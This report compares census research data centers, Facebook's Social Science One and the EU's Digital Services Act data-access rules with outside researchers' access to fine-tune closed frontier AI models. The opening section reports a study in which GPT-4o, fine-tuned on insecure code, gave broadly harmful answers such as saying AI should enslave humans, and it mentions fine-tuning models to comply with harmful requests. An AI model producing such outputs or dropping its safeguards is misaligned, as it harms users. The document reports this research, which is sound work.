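# What research data centers and platform data-access rules teach about giving outside researchers access to train frontier AI models

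## What is controlled research access, and why compare it with training access to AI models?

Controlled research access means that the holder of sensitive material lets approved outsiders study it, under conditions, without publishing it. Statistical agencies have long given this kind of access to the confidential records of households and firms. Researchers and lawmakers have since tried to arrange similar access to the data that social media platforms collect. Outside researchers now want to train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to learn how training changes them, but the companies that built the leading ones keep them closed.

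Training access is permission to change a closed model's behaviour through fine-tuning, usually without receiving the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to any input. Fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on additional data. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines. When a company offers fine-tuning through its API, a researcher uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the researcher then queries the altered model.

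Such experiments can reveal unexpected behavior that researchers could not have found by questioning the original model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning of it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did so in 20% of its responses, while the original model never did. To look for the cause, the team trained further copies. Those trained on secure code showed no similar change, and neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore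 suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters, and not just their content.

For that experiment, OpenAI sold the fine-tuning service, gave the team computing credits through its Researcher Access Program, and kept the weights. To follow the change step by step during training, Betley and colleagues used Qwen, whose weights Alibaba Cloud publishes. Another team faced a similar limit with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), OpenAI's interface offered "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying the method, so the team could say little about the direct effect of fine-tuning on safety.

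OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped admitting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 it will accept no new training jobs from the remaining customers. Anthropic's API did not offer fine-tuning as of March 2026, according to the company's *Glossary*, though customers could ask their contact about it. Academic access programs do not obviously fill the gap. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten of them and found that they mostly hand out credits, user seats or computing time. Researchers can use credits only for the services a company accepts them for.

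### Access by degrees

A company that does not publish its model's weights can still give some outsiders access to the model. It can approve or reject each person and project, decide where the work happens, and inspect results before they leave. AI researchers call this structured access. It had no standard protocols when *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) came out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has since grouped what outside evaluators might receive into three categories: access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work.

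Statistical agencies have had longer to think about such gradings. Their standard scheme is the Five Safes, which the UK Office for National Statistics developed in 2003 to describe its secure research facility. Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’* divides any access arrangement into five controls, each with its own question. Suppose an economist needs the payroll records of individual restaurants to find out whether small restaurants cut staff after a rise in the minimum wage.

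| Control | Question | In the restaurant study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The agency accepts a study of employment. It would turn down a restaurant chain that wanted to see what its rivals pay. |
| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? | The economist works at a university, takes a training course and signs a confidentiality undertaking. |
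| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | She works at a terminal with no internet connection, and the records stay on the agency's server. |
| Safe data | Could the records themselves identify someone? | The agency removes names and street addresses and leaves county, staff numbers and payroll. |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | A checker passes a statewide estimate and rejects a table with a row for the only restaurant in a small town. |

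Vetting means checking researchers, institutions and projects before access begins. Output review means inspecting results before they are released. It is part of disclosure control, the wider set of rules and methods for keeping confidential facts about a person or firm out of those results.

Ritchie wants officials to consider the five questions one at a time before weighing them together. When officials decide whether the restaurant study is an appropriate use of payroll records, Ritchie says they should judge only the purpose and assume that the agency can provide suitable people and facilities, even though the natural answer is that it depends on who is asking. Otherwise specialists steer the discussion towards their favourite subjects, with statisticians focusing on data protection and IT staff on the computing environment.

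Safety here is a matter of degree, and a strong control in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. The Five Safes website compares three ways of releasing data. With the restaurant records, the agency could publish a file for anyone to download. It would then control neither the users nor their purposes, so the file itself would have to be safe, and full anonymisation might leave the economist with little to study. It could instead license a more detailed file for her to use on her own computer, allowing for the chance that she will be careless with it. Or it could keep the most detailed records in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where researchers analyse data they cannot copy out. The enclave holds the riskiest data, but the arrangement as a whole can still be safe because the application process, training, setting and output checks compensate for that risk.

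Fine-tuning a model through an API partly resembles working with data in an enclave, because the model, like the data, never leaves its holder. But a fine-tuned model can be dangerous without revealing a fact about anyone. The Five Safes framework also leaves the hardest decisions to the people who apply it. Ritchie acknowledges that it does not settle which proposals to accept or how much risk an organisation should bear.

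### Three arrangements

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on households and businesses, together with administrative records from federal and state agencies. Outside researchers can use its restricted data only at secure facilities called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). There were 37 of these in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. The Bureau decides which projects may use its data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, Title 13 of the US Code allows outsiders to assist the Bureau as temporary staff if they swear to observe its confidentiality rules, and it sets penalties for wrongful disclosure. A 2018 statute also required what became the Standard Application Process (SAP), which *U.S. Federal Statistical System-Wide Resources* describes as a single front door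 for requests to the federal statistical agencies. These laws allow the Bureau to grant access but do not entitle any particular researcher to the data.

Social Science One, which began in 2018, depended on goodwill because no law obliged Facebook to deliver anything. Facebook held the data, eight charitable foundations provided the initial funding, and a commission of academics chose the projects. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, the partnership's founders, King and Persily (2019), explain that firms would not give any one researcher both complete access to their data and freedom to publish without approval. They therefore divided the two between different people. Senior academics on the commission would have inside access to the company but give up the right to publish freely from what they saw. Independent researchers would receive selected datasets and could publish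 as they liked. The commission thus acted as an intermediary between researchers and the data provider. Facebook chose the general topic but had no vote on individual projects.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes access a legal right. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that the platforms themselves vet researchers who want public data, such as politicians' posts. A researcher who wants non-public data, such as records of what people saw in their feeds, applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator vets the application and requests the data for the researcher. The platform can ask for changes to the request but cannot refuse it outright. The right covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to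 elections, public health and minors.

### Custodian and studied providers

A provider is the body that holds the data or the model, such as a statistical agency, a platform or an AI company. The Census Bureau is a custodian provider because it looks after data about other people. If the economist finds that restaurants cut staff, the finding may displease legislators, but it does not harm the Bureau. The Bureau does have to worry about leaks. It also has reasons to want some of the research done. Its *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require applicants to first discuss with a center's administrator whether their project is likely to benefit the Bureau's own programs.

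Facebook is a studied provider, because research on its data often examines its own conduct. An unwelcome finding can bring lawsuits, regulation or the loss of advertisers. King and Persily conceded at the outset that few companies would help with research designed solely to evaluate their own actions, unless they could learn from it how to improve their products. Persily's view later hardened. He resigned as co-chair, and in HeraldNet's *Facebook has research to reform itself, but won’t* he wrote that platforms have strong incentives to keep their internal research from the public. Persily (2022), in *Platform Transparency*, then told a US Senate subcommittee that society should not depend on the platforms' generosity. He also argued that firms will change their policies once they know that outsiders can see the same data as insiders, which, if he is right, is both the best argument for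 access and a firm's best reason to resist it.

A provider seldom has to object to being studied, because it can usually point to a real danger in the research. Persily describes researchers at New York University who gave volunteers a browser plugin that recorded the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing privacy concerns arising from its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission then clarified that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from allowing such research.

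AI companies are in a similar position when outsiders study how their models behave. Betley and colleagues recorded harmful answers from an OpenAI product, which raises questions about every business that fine-tunes one. The companies also have a sound reason for caution, since the same paper describes models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. When a company cites misuse as its reason for refusing access, an outsider can't easily tell whether it fears the misuse or what the research might find. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that AI companies are likely to favour outside collaborators who they believe will support their market interests, and suggests that a body representing several groups could mediate access instead.

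A provider may be a custodian or the subject of the study, depending on the project. Economists have used Uber's data to study the gender gap, and *Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) cites this among several collaborations as proof that simpler partnerships can work. Like those economists, a historian who wants to fine-tune a model to read old handwriting poses no threat to the company providing access. A company could approve a hundred such projects and still reject every critic, so the number of approvals is weak evidence of its willingness to face scrutiny.

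### What a precedent can show

Borrowing access rules from other fields is an established method. AlgorithmWatch's *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020) drew on legal frameworks in other domains to identify good practice for research on platforms. Ritchie writes that governments have historically made access decisions to minimise risk to their own organisations, and that academics have encouraged them by raising hypothetical worst cases while paying little attention to evidence about actual risks or the downsides of restrictions. Debate about AI models could easily rely on the same kind of speculation. Arrangements that have been used in practice provide evidence of how long applications took, what the facilities cost, which rules were workable and what the provider did when it lost interest.

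That record is limited because the three arrangements differ in who holds the data, in their legal basis and in whether researchers are studying the provider itself, so comparing them cannot isolate the feature that made one succeed or fail. Levi and Rajala noted the same difficulty in 2020, when most data partnerships were too new to show which conditions mattered, and they doubted that one model would suit every kind of data. The legal right in Europe is even newer, and Klinger and colleagues describe it as the first legal obligation on a major industry to share data with independent researchers.

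Evidence about the dangers of data access applies least well to model access. A low rate of leaks among vetted economists would be little help in estimating how often vetted researchers would misuse a fine-tuned model, or how much harm a single lapse could do. Evidence about delay, cost and reluctant providers should apply better, because those problems arise more from institutions and their incentives than from the kind of material they hold.

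## How does a census research data center work?

Most census research data centers are secure rooms on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. They grew out of the Center for Economic Studies, which the Census Bureau set up in 1982 to link its data on businesses across years and give researchers access to them. Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate in economics, visited in June 1993. He then wrote to welcome the Bureau's plan for a Boston office and said he hoped similar offices would open elsewhere, according to letter excerpts in the Census Bureau's *About Center for Economic Studies*. A National Science Foundation award established the Boston pilot in February 1994, according to the Census Bureau.

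The number of centers grew slowly at first. The Wisconsin center announced in *Census Bureau Opens 20th Research Data Center in Wisconsin* (Downs, 2015) was only the twentieth in 21 years. The Census Bureau now counts 40 open locations, three more than in February 2026, and more than 50 partner organisations. The centers were once purely a Census Bureau operation, but seven federal agencies, including the Bureau, now supply data through them directly, according to the Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*.

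One of the newest centers opened in Pittsburgh in April 2026, in a windowless basement room with ten computers. Randy Walsh, the economist who co-directs it, had spent eight years campaigning for it. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How federal confidential data contribute to the 'public good'*, he explains that researchers without a local center have to travel to another city, which deters many from writing a proposal. Job candidates had also started to mention that rival universities had a center.

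### Why every project has to help the Bureau

Title 13, the part of the US Code that governs the census, allows the Bureau to use the information it collects only for statistical purposes. In practice, that means describing groups of people or businesses, and nobody may use the records to make a decision about a particular person or firm. Title 13 also allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual reports, so outside researchers have to become temporary staff.

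Temporary staff may only assist the Bureau in its authorised work, so a project that would only advance economics does not qualify, however good it is. The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) states that the Bureau uses outside researchers "to further its agenda" and that no individual has a right to an appointment.

The Bureau builds many of its business datasets partly from information from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A second law, Title 26 (the tax code), limits the use of that information largely to the Bureau's main censuses and related surveys, so the IRS reviews any project that requests this information. Such a project must also offer the Bureau at least two benefits, while other projects need to offer only one.

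### From first contact to approval

The economist studying restaurants and the minimum wage would start by contacting the administrator of her nearest center. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), they discuss how the project would likely benefit the Bureau, whether it fits the Bureau's mandate and whether it is feasible. The administrator will probably ask for a two- or three-page overview of her questions, the datasets she wants, her methods and the results she plans to release. The Bureau expects several drafts to follow. The center's executive director must also agree to host her before she applies.

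She then submits a full application through the Standard Application Process, explaining why public data cannot answer her question. She writes out the equations she intends to estimate and shows how each dataset fits into them. She lists every outside dataset she wants to bring in and every link she wants to make between datasets. She also describes the results she will ask to take out, so that reviewers can judge early whether those results might expose a person or firm.

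At least two subject specialists read the proposal. Other staff check whether the data exist and look for policy problems and disclosure risk. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists seven criteria for deciding on proposals, including statistical purpose, benefit to the Bureau, need for restricted data, feasibility and "Maintaining Public Trust". Scientific merit is not a separate criterion, although applicants must still discuss the literature, partly to demonstrate that merit. Scientific merit was one of five criteria in the Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2020), though even then benefit to the Bureau carried the greatest weight.

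Reviewers can approve an application, reject it or ask for changes. According to the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026), the agencies publish the title, abstract and researchers' names for approved projects. For rejected projects, they publish the datasets requested and the criteria the application failed, but not the title or abstract. This at least lets outsiders see which grounds the agencies rely on. But if an administrator discourages an idea at the first meeting, it never becomes an application, so there is no public record of it.

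### How the benefit rule shapes research

The Bureau recognises thirteen kinds of benefit, and an applicant has to say which her project will provide. They include improving data quality (criterion 5), enhancing data through methods such as linking records across time (criterion 7), identifying gaps in what the Bureau collects (criterion 9), and producing estimates that describe the population (criterion 11).

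The first four criteria are closed to projects that use tax information, which the Census Bureau's business records generally contain. In the 2020 guidelines, the Bureau listed even the payroll figures in its census of manufacturers as tax data. A study of the minimum wage therefore generally can't use criterion 3, making census data more useful for analysing public policy, although it seems the natural choice. The economist would probably have to present her employment estimates under criterion 11 and add something else, such as a comparison of the Bureau's payroll figures with an outside source.

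The guidelines include a sample timeline for a five-year study of foreign trade. It lists 29 tasks, each with the numbers of the criteria it serves.

| Year | Task | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Link records of foreign transactions to a survey of goods shipments | 5, 7, 11 |
| 2 | Draft a paper with estimates for each industry | 11 |
| 3 | Draft a report on how far the data overstate imports at ports | 5 |
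| 4 | Revise the first paper in response to a journal's referees | 11 |
| 5 | Report on the limitations of a data product on state imports | 7 |
| 5 | Produce the final linked dataset | 7 |

Fourteen of the 29 tasks count only towards criterion 11, and these are mostly ordinary academic work such as running models, drafting papers and answering referees. Five count only towards criteria 5 or 7, and a trade economist would be least likely to do these unprompted. The other ten count towards a mixture of criteria. If the sample is typical, the rule mainly adds work to a study rather than changing its research question, because criterion 11 covers almost any estimate about people or firms. The Census Bureau confirms that most proposals use this criterion.

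The extra work can be valuable. Some teams have checked whether mergers and acquisitions listed in outside records appeared in the Census Bureau's register of businesses, and reported the mismatches to its staff. Others tested how question wording affected answers when a continuous survey replaced the long form of the once-a-decade census. The Bureau regards such research as a check on its decisions about definitions, coding and editing, whose consequences become clear only when someone analyses the records.

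The rule still favours people who know what the Bureau wants. The SAP Portal guide says many researchers struggle to develop benefits that reviewers will accept. Better documentation for other academics is welcome but may not count, because the Bureau might not be able to use it in its own work. The Bureau advises applicants to read about its current programs and choose a benefit connected with them. It also suggests designing the extra analysis to reuse the main study's data preparation, which limits the extra work but ties the benefit to data the applicant already wanted to study.

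### Limits on topics

Because Title 13 restricts the records to statistical use, researchers cannot work with them for legal, regulatory or commercial purposes. Under the guidelines, a proposal should also leave out any analysis that others could perceive as having such a purpose. The restaurant economist could estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but she could not use the records to help a labour inspector find restaurants that underpay their staff or to help a chain decide where to open a branch.

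She should not recommend a particular minimum wage in her proposal either. The Bureau's wording has become stricter. In 2020 it wrote that proposals were "not expected to make specific policy recommendations", which could mean that applicants did not have to make any. In the *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2024), and again in 2026, the Census Bureau expects proposals "not to make" such recommendations. The 2020 version also advised anyone using business data to avoid the word "policy" and to write "decision maker" instead of "policy maker".

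A project can evaluate a policy. One of the Census Bureau's examples of a useful project is an assessment of whether welfare reform worked, although the example appears under a criterion that projects with tax data cannot use. Researchers can therefore produce evidence that legislators will use, if they frame the project as statistics and leave policy recommendations to others.

Researchers may not bring in party registrations, campaign contributions or any other data from which someone could infer a person's political party. An economist could not, for example, match restaurant owners to their political donations to see whether Republicans and Democrats responded differently to the same wage law.

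The Bureau may also decline proposals on "sensitive topics or populations". The guidelines do not define the phrase, but advise applicants to consult their administrator early if a topic might be sensitive. The public trust criterion gives reviewers similar discretion. The Bureau has good reason to care how the public sees its research, because it depends on people answering its surveys. But without a list of forbidden topics, applicants may avoid subjects the Bureau would have accepted, and nobody can count the studies this prevents.

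### Inside the enclave

The economist can start work once the project is approved and she has passed a background check and taken an oath. She sits at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive, and uses it to control a session on the Bureau's servers, where all the data stay. The room has no internet access, and she cannot bring in a laptop or a USB drive. She shares a project space on the server with her co-authors, who may work from other centers.

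The servers run Linux and offer standard statistical packages such as Stata, SAS, R and Python. A team that needs other software has to justify it and pay for the licence. Researchers can write programs inside the room or elsewhere, but they have to send code written elsewhere through the administrator. Bureau staff upload any outside data. If the economist later wants a dataset that was not in her proposal, she must explain how it fits the benefits she promised.

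The Bureau also controls how researchers link records. Business datasets share identifiers, so the economist could link a restaurant's records from one survey to another herself. For records on people, staff replace names and Social Security numbers with a code called a Protected Identification Key, which lets researchers follow a person across datasets without learning who that person is. Only staff can attach these keys to outside data. Walsh told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the Bureau has to approve every link and that he never sees a name.

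Some combinations of data are still forbidden because the match itself would reveal confidential information. For example, if the economist brought in a list of restaurants and every one matched a confidential record, she would learn that all of them were in the Bureau's data. A project also cannot hold both the public and confidential versions of the same survey records, because comparing them could reveal how the Bureau disguises the public version.

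Some researchers can eventually work remotely. The Census Bureau considers this only for projects without tax data, and new researchers have to begin in the secure room. The restaurant study would probably have to stay there throughout.

### Keeping to the plan, and closing the project

A typical project lasts three to five years, counted from the day a team member first logs in. On each anniversary the lead researcher reports progress towards the promised benefits. She may pursue only the research described in her proposal. According to the Census Bureau, this rules out even new lines of inquiry within the project's overall theme. She can ask to expand the scope, but expansions are rare and no project gets more than two. The Bureau enforces the limit by refusing to release results outside the approved scope.

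To get an extension, the economist must apply at least 90 days before the project ends and explain why she needs more time to deliver the benefits she promised the Bureau. Wanting to explore something new does not justify an extension.

To finish her project, she must give the Bureau at least one public working paper and one Technical Report, which documents her data, programs and findings in enough detail for others to reproduce the benefits. She must also file a Post-Project Certification, in which she compares the benefits she delivered with those she proposed, explains any she could not produce and suggests how the Bureau might use her findings. Until she files the certification, the Bureau withholds her final results and will not let her return for another project.

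If a journal asks for revisions after the project has closed, the researcher can reopen it up to twice, for up to a year each time. Her request must include the referees' comments and state what new benefits the Bureau will get from the additional work.

### What the centers have made possible

Walsh's best-known example is the Opportunity Atlas, part of the economist Raj Chetty's research on how the neighbourhood where children grow up affects their later lives. Walsh says all of that work relied on confidential data in the census data centers. The research needs records that link where people lived to what happened to them afterwards, which Walsh says researchers can get only in these centers.

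Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used the gradual spread of centers across the country to study how access to confidential data affects economics research. They found that the centers increased the use of the data and helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading outlets, even though the Bureau is reluctant to see policy recommendations in proposals. Some of the gain went to economists who had not used the data themselves but took up related topics and similar methods.

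Centers do not open at random, though. Pittsburgh got one because its economists spent years pressing for it, and a department that does so may already be hiring people who would publish well without a center. The benefits are also uneven. *Restricted-Access Data in Economics* reports that use of the Bureau's confidential data is growing but remains largely limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions.

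### What would carry over to training access

The physical arrangement is the part that best applies to AI models, since fine-tuning through an API already keeps the model with the company that holds it. But an economist in a data center can examine individual records and write her own analysis, while OpenAI's fine-tuning interface did not specify the training method it used. A closer equivalent of the data center would let researchers run their own training code on the company's machines and inspect the changed weights there, but not copy them out.

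Setting the research plan in advance would be harder. Under rules like the Bureau's, Betley and colleagues might have had to stop after their surprising result and get permission before training more copies of the model to find the cause. If the model's developer ran the approval process, it would be deciding whether to allow research into its own model's bad behavior.

A purpose test could keep out people who want a model for something other than research, but much depends on whose purposes count. The Bureau can ask for benefits to itself without doing much harm because, as a custodian provider, it wants accurate statistics, and a researcher who finds errors in its data is helping it. An AI company could use almost the same wording to require that every project improve its products. A study of how to make fine-tuning safer would pass. A study comparing how easily different companies' models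 lose their safeguards would be useful to customers and regulators, but the company with the weakest safeguards would have little reason to conclude that the study benefited it.

The ban on regulatory purposes would cause even more trouble for research on AI models. At the Bureau, it helps assure firms that their survey answers will not be used against them. Researchers studying an AI company's model would not be using answers given in confidence, and a ban on research that anyone could perceive as regulatory would exclude many of the studies a government most needs.

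The Bureau generally keeps the Technical Reports that researchers must submit in secure storage, open only to its staff and authorised researchers, and publishes only the abstracts. It has a good reason, since the reports often contain confidential figures. But if an AI company copied this arrangement, it could receive a detailed account of its model's faults while the public saw only an abstract.

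## How is confidential information kept out of published results?

Removing names from a table does not always make it safe to publish, because a row for a town's only restaurant still reveals what that restaurant pays. The research data centers rely on output review to catch such cases. Facebook's main release through Social Science One relied heavily on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the numbers before researchers see them.

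### Getting a result out of the enclave

The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) treats graphs, computer programs and sentences describing a finding as output, as well as tables. According to the Census Bureau, researchers may not take even handwritten notes of uncleared results out of the room.

To take results out, the restaurant economist prepares a request with supporting figures, including the number of firms behind each estimate. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), her center's administrator checks the request and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who either approves it or takes it to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. After approval, the Bureau sends her the files electronically.

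Regression results are easier to clear for release than tables. The Census Bureau wants output to consist mainly of model estimates, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment, with only enough descriptive statistics to support them. Such an estimate draws on many firms and usually reveals less about any one of them than a total does.

### Small groups and dominant firms

The simplest check requires every published number to cover at least three people, households or firms. For data that include tax information, as the restaurant records generally do, the minimum rises as the area gets smaller: three firms for a national estimate, ten for a state, 20 for a smaller area such as a county, and 100 for a ZIP code.

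The Bureau also restricts statistics that could be one firm's actual figure. A median is often one firm's figure, so the economist has to average at least 11 observations around the middle instead. She can release a maximum only if at least 11 firms share it. She rounds most estimates to four significant digits and reports any count of firms below 15 as "N < 15".

A published total can expose a dominant firm even when it covers many firms. Suppose the restaurant firms in one state have a combined payroll of $100 million. The largest pays $70 million, the second largest pays $27 million, and a dozen others pay the remaining $3 million. The second firm can subtract its own $27 million from the published total and learn that its largest rival pays at most $73 million, which is within 5% of the actual figure.

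The Bureau's p-percent rule blocks such totals. Reviewers take the total, T, and subtract the two largest contributions, x₁ and x₂. The total is unsafe if what remains is less than p% of the largest contribution:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

If p is 10, the smaller firms would need a combined payroll of at least $7 million, which is 10% of the largest firm's $70 million. They have only $3 million, so the economist cannot publish the total. The second firm's guess is too high by exactly the smaller firms' combined payroll, so if a total passes the rule, the guess is at least 10% too high.

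The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret because a firm that knew it could estimate a rival's payroll more closely. In the same example, if the smaller firms paid exactly $7 million, the total would be $104 million and would pass. The second firm could subtract its own payroll and get $77 million for all the other firms combined. If it also knew that p was 10, it could divide by 1.1 and learn that its rival paid at most $70 million, which is the true figure.

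For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses a different concentration rule, which blocks a total if the two largest firms account for more than a secret percentage of it. Many regression tables need only a lighter check, which confirms that no one or two firms supply too many of the observations.

When a number fails, the Bureau prefers the researcher to merge categories, for example by combining restaurants with hotels. Otherwise she can leave the cell blank. But if the table still shows the total and every other cell, a reader can work out the missing number, so she usually has to blank out a second cell.

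### Subtraction between tables

Two tables can each pass every check and still reveal confidential information when compared. Suppose 12 firms run seafood restaurants in a state, and no firm dominates the payroll. The economist publishes their combined payroll of $8.4 million. In a later paper she leaves out firms that opened after 2015 and reports $7.73 million for the remaining 11. Both groups exceed the state minimum of ten firms. But anyone with a business directory can see that only one firm opened after 2015, and subtraction shows that its payroll is about $670,000. Rounding the totals to four digits hardly helps, because the result is still accurate to within about $1,000.

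This is the differencing problem. The Bureau calls the leftover firm an implicit sample. It applies the usual checks to implicit samples whenever a researcher requests the same statistic for a sample and for part of that sample. The 11-firm total would fail because the implicit sample contains one firm.

Implicit samples are harder to find when researchers divide the data in several ways. In one of the Bureau's examples, a researcher studies 100 firms, of which 48 have employees and 30 are large. Those three numbers do not reveal how many large firms have employees. If the researcher adds that 27 do, a reader can work out the size of every group:

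| Group | How a reader finds the number | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with employees | Published | 27 |
| Large, no employees | 30 − 27 | 3 |
| Small, with employees | 48 − 27 | 21 |
| Small, no employees | 100 − 27 − 3 − 21 | 49 |

The researcher now has to show that results for the three large firms without employees would be safe to publish, even though she never asked to publish anything about them.

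The rule can make mistakes hard to correct. If the economist releases results and then finds that one firm was not a restaurant, the corrected sample differs from the old one by a single firm, so the Bureau may refuse to release the new results. It advises researchers not to publish results from samples that might still change.

Researchers also have to consider earlier releases from their own project and other projects, as well as the Bureau's published statistics. The Bureau concedes that it may be impossible to know every earlier release from a sample, but it expects researchers to keep track of at least their own.

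The danger grows with the amount published, because someone with enough statistics can start to reconstruct the underlying records. The Disclosure Review Board therefore has to review any request that takes the total above 5,000 estimates from a sample, or above one estimate for every 30 people or firms. With 3,000 restaurant firms, the economist would reach the second limit after 100 estimates. A coefficient and its standard error together count as one estimate, and so does each data point on a graph.

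She can save some of this allowance by reporting only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. Such statements generally do not count towards the limit and need fewer checks. But calling an effect "large" reveals something about its size, so the full checks apply.

These rules are practical, but they depend on reviewers anticipating what an intruder might know. The Bureau wrote in 2023 that its traditional methods were no longer enough to protect against people with sufficient computing power and outside information.

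### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one person from a published result, whatever else the attacker knows. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines this limit by how well an attacker who sees the result can tell which of two datasets produced it, when the datasets are identical except for one person's record. If the attacker can barely do better than guessing, the result reveals almost nothing about that person.

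A method can achieve this only by including some randomness. Call the method M, the two datasets S and S′, and any set of possible results E. The method satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair of datasets and every E:

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(S′) is in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit, and is often one in 100,000 or less. Apart from that allowance, a record makes no difference at ε = 0. It can make a result up to about 1.65 times as likely at ε = 0.5, and up to about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

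The Gaussian mechanism is a common way to meet the definition. It adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero to the true answer. The necessary spread depends on how much one record could change that answer, a quantity called the sensitivity. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of this size is sufficient:

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

One person can change a count of people by only 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7. That hardly affects a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 5 almost useless. Halving ε doubles the noise. Payroll totals are much harder to protect this way, since removing one large firm could change a total by millions of dollars.

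Privacy loss adds up when a provider answers more than one question. If it answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise each time, a researcher could average the answers and cut the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 1. Under the simplest rule, the provider adds up the epsilons and deltas of all its answers. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 therefore have a combined ε of at most 5, which allows one record to make a set of results up to 148 times as likely. More exact calculations for Gaussian noise give a lower total, but it still rises with every answer. The provider can set a limit, called a privacy budget, and stop answering once it is reached. The Census Bureau's cap on estimates has a similar purpose but no mathematical guarantee.

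### Noise in the Facebook URLs dataset

Facebook added Gaussian noise to its URLs dataset before giving researchers access. The dataset covers about 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times. One table, with more than 634 billion rows, counts how many users viewed, clicked, shared, liked or commented on each link. Facebook broke these counts down by month, country, age and gender, and for Americans also by the political pages they followed (Messing, 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*).

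The noise protects each single action, such as one user's click on one link, rather than everything that user did. Someone who clicked on thousands of links would therefore get weaker protection overall. Facebook compensated by adding more noise to columns in which people had taken more actions. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the result was close to protecting all the actions of 99% of users. The paper calls action-level protection a "principled compromise" and urges organisations that use it to keep working towards full protection for each user.

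People see many more links than they share, so views needed by far the most noise. The noise added to views has a standard deviation of 2,228, compared with 10 for most of the other columns, according to the dataset's codebook. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022) reports a privacy guarantee for views of ε = 0.349 with δ = 0.00001. Ignoring δ, an attacker who started out 50% confident could become at most about 59% confident.

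Suppose 300 women aged 25 to 34 in Germany viewed a link in one month. If the added noise had a standard deviation of 2,228, the published number would usually fall between about −4,100 and 4,700. A researcher could not tell from it whether anyone in the group had seen the link. But if she averaged 10,000 such cells with a true mean of 300, the positive and negative errors would largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the noise in the average would be 2,228 divided by √10,000, or about 22, so the average would usually fall between about 256 and 344.

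Adding up the cells for one link is much less effective. The *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes a version with three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, or 651 cells per link in one country. The noise in their sum would have a standard deviation of about 57,000 views. Many of those cells contain only noise, because Facebook had to include later months even if nobody saw the link any more. Meta therefore recommends focusing on the first month after someone posted a link, when most people engage with it. A single month has 21 cells, which reduces the standard deviation to about 10,000 views, but that is still too much noise to study a false story that reached 5,000 people.

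Researchers can run many analyses on the noisy dataset without reducing privacy further, because Facebook added the noise only once. Calculating new statistics from the original data would reduce it further. Meta says this is why it could not supply all the medians, ranges and other summaries that researchers requested.

### Was the noise worth its cost?

Some of the researchers with access argued that Facebook was protecting data that didn't need it, because the links were public and the dataset contained totals for groups instead of records about individuals. Facebook's own CrowdTangle tool showed exact numbers of reactions to public posts. The critics also asked why Facebook left out links with fewer than 100 public shares if the noise already guaranteed privacy. They thought the noise would do the most damage to research on disinformation, which often concerns a small number of links.

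The founders of Social Science One had not considered noise necessary either. They wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected group totals, vetted researchers and audits of every analysis to be enough. They accepted differential privacy, which adds noise to the data, to satisfy Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

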